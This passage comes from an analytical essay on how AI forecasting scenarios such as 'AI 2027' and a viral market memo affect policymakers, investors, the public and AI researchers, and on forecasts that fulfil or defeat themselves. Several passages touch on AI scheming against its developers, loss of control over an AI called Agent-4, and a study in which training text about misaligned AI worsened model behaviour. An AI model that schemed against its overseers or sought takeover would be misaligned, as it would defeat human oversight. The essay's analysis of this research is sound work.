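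Scenarios may have contributed to this, but campaigning is at least as plausible an explanation. Hansard shows that Lord Hunt, who opened the moratorium debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. Baroness Berger, whose question prompted Lord Leong's remark about 2030, works through ControlAI to lead the campaign that Fortune describes. Scientists also have access to politicians. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators for September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Some of these people may have taken ideas from scenarios, so both explanations could be partly right.

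A policy that shares a scenario's unusual details may have been influenced by it. If Congress created a committee of officials and company managers to decide whether a company could keep using a suspect AI, *AI 2027* would be a plausible source. The Sanders and Casar bill has much less in common with it. Superintelligence arrives in both endings of *AI 2027*, and *AI 2040* recommends delaying it. The bill would ban it permanently, which is closer to what campaigners for a halt have been asking for.

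The claim that scenarios influence officials slowly is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that the effect hasn't arrived yet. A fairer test would be to ask the same officials every year which options they would consider in an AI emergency and where they first heard of each. If more of them began to mention data centre inspections and traced the idea to a scenario, the defenders would have a good case. But if superintelligence arrives as soon as the *AI 2027* team now expects, influence that takes five years will come too late.

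### Proposals for foresight offices

Several recent proposals would make someone in government responsible for forecasts. The most detailed is Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Mahmood argues that a small office tracking AI trends could have warned years in advance that AI would run short of electricity, because the demand was predictable by 2022 at the latest. The trend is easier to pick out in hindsight, since an office in 2022 would also have been tracking trends that later stopped and would have had to guess which would continue. An early warning might still have been useful, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

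Mahmood wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do this work. It has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received only $30 million since it began in 2024. Mahmood proposes giving it $50–100 million a year. The centre would receive voluntary, confidential reports from AI companies and send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the President's national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and leaders of congressional committees. Mahmood also wants Congress to give the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats a legal mandate and more influence over other agencies. Mahmood (2026) cited the paper in testimony to a House committee two weeks after publishing it.

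This would address some of the prediction market's problems, because the work would have a permanent owner and officials would hear about changes within months. Writing the task into law might also help, since one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that agencies produce only what the law requires. Sarma and colleagues also want direction from senior officials. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence resume crowd forecasting to complement traditional analysis.

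Of the 25 interviewees, 60% supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Many thought a powerful supporter would help more, such as an under secretary who kept asking to see the forecasts. But a programme that depends on one person's support may end when that person leaves.

Mahmood's proposal does less to address unwelcome forecasts. Its aim is for America to win the AI race, so an analyst who concluded that the country should slow down might struggle to get that into the quarterly report. Companies that report voluntarily can also leave out information that might lead to regulation.

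The quarterly report would cover the state of international competition in AI, but a cabinet secretary could read every issue without learning what to do. An extra page could remedy this by listing the decisions she faces in the next three months, the forecast that would change each one, and what she decided on each item in the previous list. After two years, Congress would have eight of these pages and could check whether the forecasts had changed any decisions.

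## Effects on the public, investors and AI researchers

Officials are a small part of the audience for AI scenarios. In February 2026 the AI executive Matt Shumer posted an essay telling white-collar workers to be afraid, and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had 85 million views by the end of the month. The view count doesn't measure how many people read the essay or acted on it.

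### What alarming accounts do to public opinion

People who read about the future of AI can vote differently, write to a politician, retrain, choose another degree or change how much they save. Survey experiments give some idea of how likely they are to do these things.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present harms. People were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

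Greater concern doesn't always change which policies people want. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the current and possible future effects of automation on jobs. She convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade didn't change.

People seem to respond more to information about their own situation. In 2023, Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues told German workers how easily machines could do their occupation. Willingness to take further training rose by about five percentage points among those in the most automatable occupations. A dental nurse would learn a lot about programmers' prospects from *AI 2027*, but very little about her own.

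These experiments used headlines or short pieces of information and measured opinions and intentions, so they are weak evidence about what people do after spending an hour reading a long scenario. Many readers may already agree with a scenario's main lesson before they start. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those people already favor caution, but a scenario might persuade some of them to vote on the issue.

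Shumer told workers that their biggest advantage was to act early, by understanding AI and adapting to it, according to Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026). But an accountant could adapt by learning to use AI or by leaving accountancy, and this advice doesn't help her choose.

Current data may not settle such choices either. According to Fortune, Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, had recently said that people judge the economy by sensational material on their phones. At the time, advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. That was a good reason for a working engineer not to panic, but a student starting a four-year degree needed to know what demand for engineers would be in 2030.

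### The Citrini memo

Investors can act on a scenario within minutes, and the effect of their trades is visible in prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) describes its plot in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The unemployed cut their spending and default on their mortgages. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. Citrini called this a scenario and not a forecast.

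On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. The market commentator DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) instead pointed to President Trump's new 15% tariffs and fear of competition from AI, and did not mention Citrini. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

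Individual companies' share prices provide better clues. Choe reports several of the day's falls, and Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* reports others, citing CNBC.

| Company | Fall on Monday | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | Disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13% | New programming features in Anthropic's Claude Code |
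| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| American Express | 7% | Citrini's memo, which traders were discussing |
| Mastercard | Nearly 6% | Citrini's memo |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snow and high winds |

The case for Citrini's influence is strongest for the card companies. In the memo, AI agents find ways to avoid card fees, and American Express loses customers as office workers lose their jobs. IBM and CrowdStrike had other news that could have affected their shares. Software shares had already been falling for months and were down 24% for the year.

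The S&P 500 and the Dow each rose 0.8% on Tuesday, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026). The S&P 500 recovered about three-quarters of Monday's loss, and the Dow just under half. IBM gained 2.7%, but American Express fell another 0.3%. So the memo may have affected the shares it discussed for longer than it affected the market as a whole, although two days of prices can't establish that.

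### Information or attention

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman points out that the memo contained no news. He compares the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and thinks both audiences were already nervous.

Investors can react to old facts when somebody presents them well. On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a possible cancer treatment from a small company, EntreMed. Its shares rose from about $12 at Friday's close to near $52 at Monday's. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev showed in 2001 that the scientific journal *Nature* and the *Times* had both reported the finding more than five months before the story. EntreMed's shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, so a lasting change in price doesn't prove that investors learned anything new.

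A text without new facts can still inform someone who hadn't noticed what the known facts implied. An investor might have known about AI agents and card fees without connecting them. The memo could have shown her the connection, much as the official discovered that a government can place staff inside an AI company. Whether this improved her decision depends on how good the idea was.

Most of the economists who commented on the memo's larger argument rejected it. Tyler Cowen called it "incorrect right off the bat", and Noah Smith called it "just a scary bedtime story", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Krugman thinks AI could wreck some industries, but that lower prices would let other people spend more. He could see AI causing a recession only if those who lost out had borrowed heavily and had to cut their spending very sharply,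 and he found no evidence of that. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, added that replacing office workers would take far more computing power. If that demand made computing more expensive than human labour for some tasks, companies would keep people in those tasks.

The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a survey of finance experts on whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially lower the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, thought the scenario had large organisations reacting much faster than they plausibly could.

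Investors who sold the whole market on Monday were not following the memo's scenario, in which early layoffs raise profits and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 in October 2026 before it crashes. Someone who took this literally in February, when the index was near 6,900, should have bought and planned to sell in the autumn. The index was at about 7,400 in early December, so anyone who sold at Monday's close had missed a gain of about 8%.

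But a trader doesn't have to believe a scenario for it to affect what she should do, because other people may act on it. If she thinks the memo is nonsense but expects others to sell American Express on Monday morning, she may be better off selling first and buying back later. Something similar may have happened with interest rates. The market strategist Emons noted in *The AI Iceberg* that contracts tied to the Federal Reserve's policy now implied that rates would reach a new low by June 2028, the date on Citrini's memo.

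This suggests that the memo mostly drew attention to a worry investors already had, and perhaps gave a few a new idea about card companies. Investors may still respond to the content of AI news in other cases. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) analysed 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks and found that share returns reflected companies' exposure to at least one type of risk, but not to every type.

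Different scenarios also give savers conflicting forecasts of share prices. The Dow passes one million in *AI 2027*'s race ending, while shares collapse in Citrini's scenario. Even somebody with a firm view of where AI is going can lose money if prices fall first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, went on to run an investment fund. The fund lost 67% in one month of 2026, according to *Wall Street’s AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026), and he is still betting heavily on AI.

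### Researchers who may have little time

AI researchers choose what to work on, where to work and how quickly they need results. Kokotajlo said in *forecasts vs. fiction* that many people at AI companies already expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy making it happen to write about it. If so, they learned little from the dates in his scenario.

They may have surprised other researchers more. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the automation of all human labour. Wording shifted some answers by 10 to 15 years, so a researcher who plans her career around her own estimate should check which question she is answering.

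In January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, asked in a post what the plan was if AGI was coming soon. He imagined an AI company that fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted a good plan to give that company, and didn't think anyone had published one.

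Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must keep its models from being stolen, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its developers. He therefore gave priority to readable AI reasoning, better monitoring, ways to control an AI that might be hostile, tests, security and research on scheming. He gave lower priority to work that might take longer to produce results, such as fully understanding what happens inside a model. He considered the list far from sufficient, but it can change what a researcher works on now, and it needs only a date and a deadline to do that.

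At least one leading company has based its choice of research on when powerful AI might arrive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they therefore focused on safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. The paper is good evidence that timelines affect research plans, but not that *AI 2027* affected them, since that scenario came out a day later.

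In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and other groups urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor AI reasoning. This request matches *AI 2027* more closely, because the loss of readable reasoning is one of the scenario's turning points. Kokotajlo was among the researchers, and the scenario may have helped persuade some of the others to join. But Hobbhahn had included the same recommendation in his list in January, and Kokotajlo had argued for it before he wrote the scenario.

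Reports that people moved into AI safety because of *AI 2027* are the most direct evidence of its effect on careers, but nobody has counted these people or asked them what they would have done otherwise.

Researchers can get more from writing scenarios than from reading them. In exercises run by Kokotajlo's team, people had three hours to write a scenario and an hour to read one another's. Two colleagues who did this could find where their scenarios diverged, for example on whether automated research leads to an explosion in AI's abilities, and then look for evidence on that question.

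While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals gain a reason to call for safety rules. A researcher who wants companies to disclose more might therefore find the company in third place more receptive.

### Whether forecasting a race could start one

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A published forecast can change the events it forecasts in the same way, an effect known as reflexivity.

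Huang accuses *AI 2027* of making the outcome it warns about more likely. In a post quoted in *Hyperstition*, she objects to "trying to make scary outcomes seem unavoidable" and to obscuring the points where people could intervene. Dai and Huang compare this effect to venture capital, where hype attracts money to a product and the money helps it win the market. Dai adds a Cold War example, in which a government that assumes its rival wants to escalate sees every move as proof and responds in ways that cause an escalation.

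Kokotajlo takes part of this charge seriously. He worries that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money, and will cite China or a reckless competitor as a reason to cut corners on safety. He says this keeps him up at night a bit. But he argues that the companies are looking for excuses to do what they already want to do and would find other excuses without his help, whereas the public needs to know where AI is heading.

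Huang thinks the forecaster underrates his own influence. The forecaster could still be right about his influence on the companies, because they already had strong reasons to race, whereas the public had heard much less about the subject. His defence is weaker for officials who haven't decided how to treat China.

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example of a forecast that changed an industry. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule, and their trade association used it as the baseline for its plans. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

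AI companies want faster progress, much as chip companies wanted Moore's law to come true, even though nobody wants the race ending of *AI 2027*. A chief executive who reads that competitors will have a superhuman coder by March 2027 might adopt that date as her own target. Sarma and colleagues think shared timelines could also help people coordinate safety research and regulation, but they warn that forecasters and people at AI companies belong to the same social circles, so they can all make the same mistake.

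A simple model shows how a forecast could start a race or prevent one. Suppose two companies can each be careful or race, and one of them values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 4 |

If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will race, being careful has an expected value of 6.0 and racing 5.2, so it is careful. If a scenario raises its estimate to 60%, being careful is worth 4.0 and racing 4.8, so it races. If the rival reads the same scenario and reasons the same way, both companies race, which makes the forecast come true.

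Suppose the scenario also convinces the company that it would lose control of any AI it built in a hurry. Racing is then worth 2 if the rival is careful and 0 if the rival races. Even with a 60% chance that the rival will race, being careful has an expected value of 4.0, compared with 0.8 for racing.

*AI 2027* describes both a race with China and a loss of control over an AI called Agent-4, so its effect depends on which part readers believe. The danger is that they accept the predictions about China and dismiss those about Agent-4, which is roughly how the critic SE Gyges thinks most people read it.

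### Stories that AI systems read

AI systems also learn from scenarios, because developers train them on text from the internet. Sun asked Kokotajlo whether an AI that read *AI 2027* might conclude that AIs are supposed to take over. Kokotajlo compared a company with this problem to a space agency that finds raccoons living in its rocket. The agency should remove the raccoons, he said, but nobody should get on the rocket, because an agency that let raccoons in has probably made other mistakes.

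Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small language models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

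The researchers added many documents, whereas *AI 2027* is one story among decades of science fiction about hostile machines. Not publishing it would probably have made very little difference. Developers can do much more by changing their training data.

### Readers who give up

A forecast can also help bring about a bad outcome by discouraging people who might have prevented it. As evidence, Huang cites a friend in AI safety who found *AI 2027* depressing. Forlini (2026) made a similar complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, after a former Anthropic researcher wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini objected that posts like this leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

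Research on other frightening messages is more encouraging. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, from studies mostly about health and safety. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect in the intended direction, and the researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired. The messages worked better when they also assured people that they could do what was recommended and that it would help.

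These results are evidence against the claim that fear generally makes people give up, but they support Huang's request for points where readers could act. They may not apply to readers of *AI 2027*, because a smoker who reads a health warning can greatly reduce his own risk by quitting, while a reader of the scenario can do much less about the Oversight Committee.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

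A self-fulfilling forecast looks right because people reacted to it. A warning that people act on can look wrong for the same reason.

Suppose observers think a warning about AI is equally likely to be sound or a false alarm. If it is sound, the risk of disaster is 60% without new safety rules and 5% with them. If it is a false alarm, the risk is 5% either way. Governments pass the rules and no disaster occurs. That result was 95% likely in both cases, so it gives no reason to trust the warning more or less. But an observer who forgets about the rules will think the chance of avoiding disaster was 40% if the warning was sound and 95% if it was a false alarm, and will conclude that there is only about a 30% chance that the warning was sound.

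Scientists can sometimes work out what would have happened without a policy. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without that agreement and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. They could do this because they understood the chemistry, but nobody has a comparable model of AI.

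Forecasters can abuse this argument by claiming every failed prediction as a success. They should at least be able to name who acted on the warning and explain how that changed the outcome. In 2025, AI progressed at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, but no government had slowed AI down in response to the scenario, so its forecasters can't credit their warning for the slower pace. They would have a much better case if the United States and China agreed to a pause in 2027 and superintelligence didn't arrive.

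A forecaster can try to allow for her own influence. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can still be accurate after people react to it. Suppose that the risk of a disaster is 60% if she publishes nothing, and that every 10 points of risk in her forecast frighten governments into removing 5. If she publishes x%, the risk becomes

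60 − 0.5x

If she publishes 60%, the risk falls to 30%, so her forecast is too high. If she then publishes 30%, governments relax and the risk rises to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% stays accurate after she publishes it, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40.

But she would protect people best by publishing 100% rather than 40%. The risk would then fall to 10%, at least until governments noticed that she was exaggerating. A forecaster aiming for accuracy would therefore publish a different number from one aiming for safety.

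She can avoid this conflict by publishing two conditional forecasts, a 60% risk if governments do nothing and a 10% risk if they do everything she recommends. Both can remain true however governments react, and the difference between them gives governments a reason to act.
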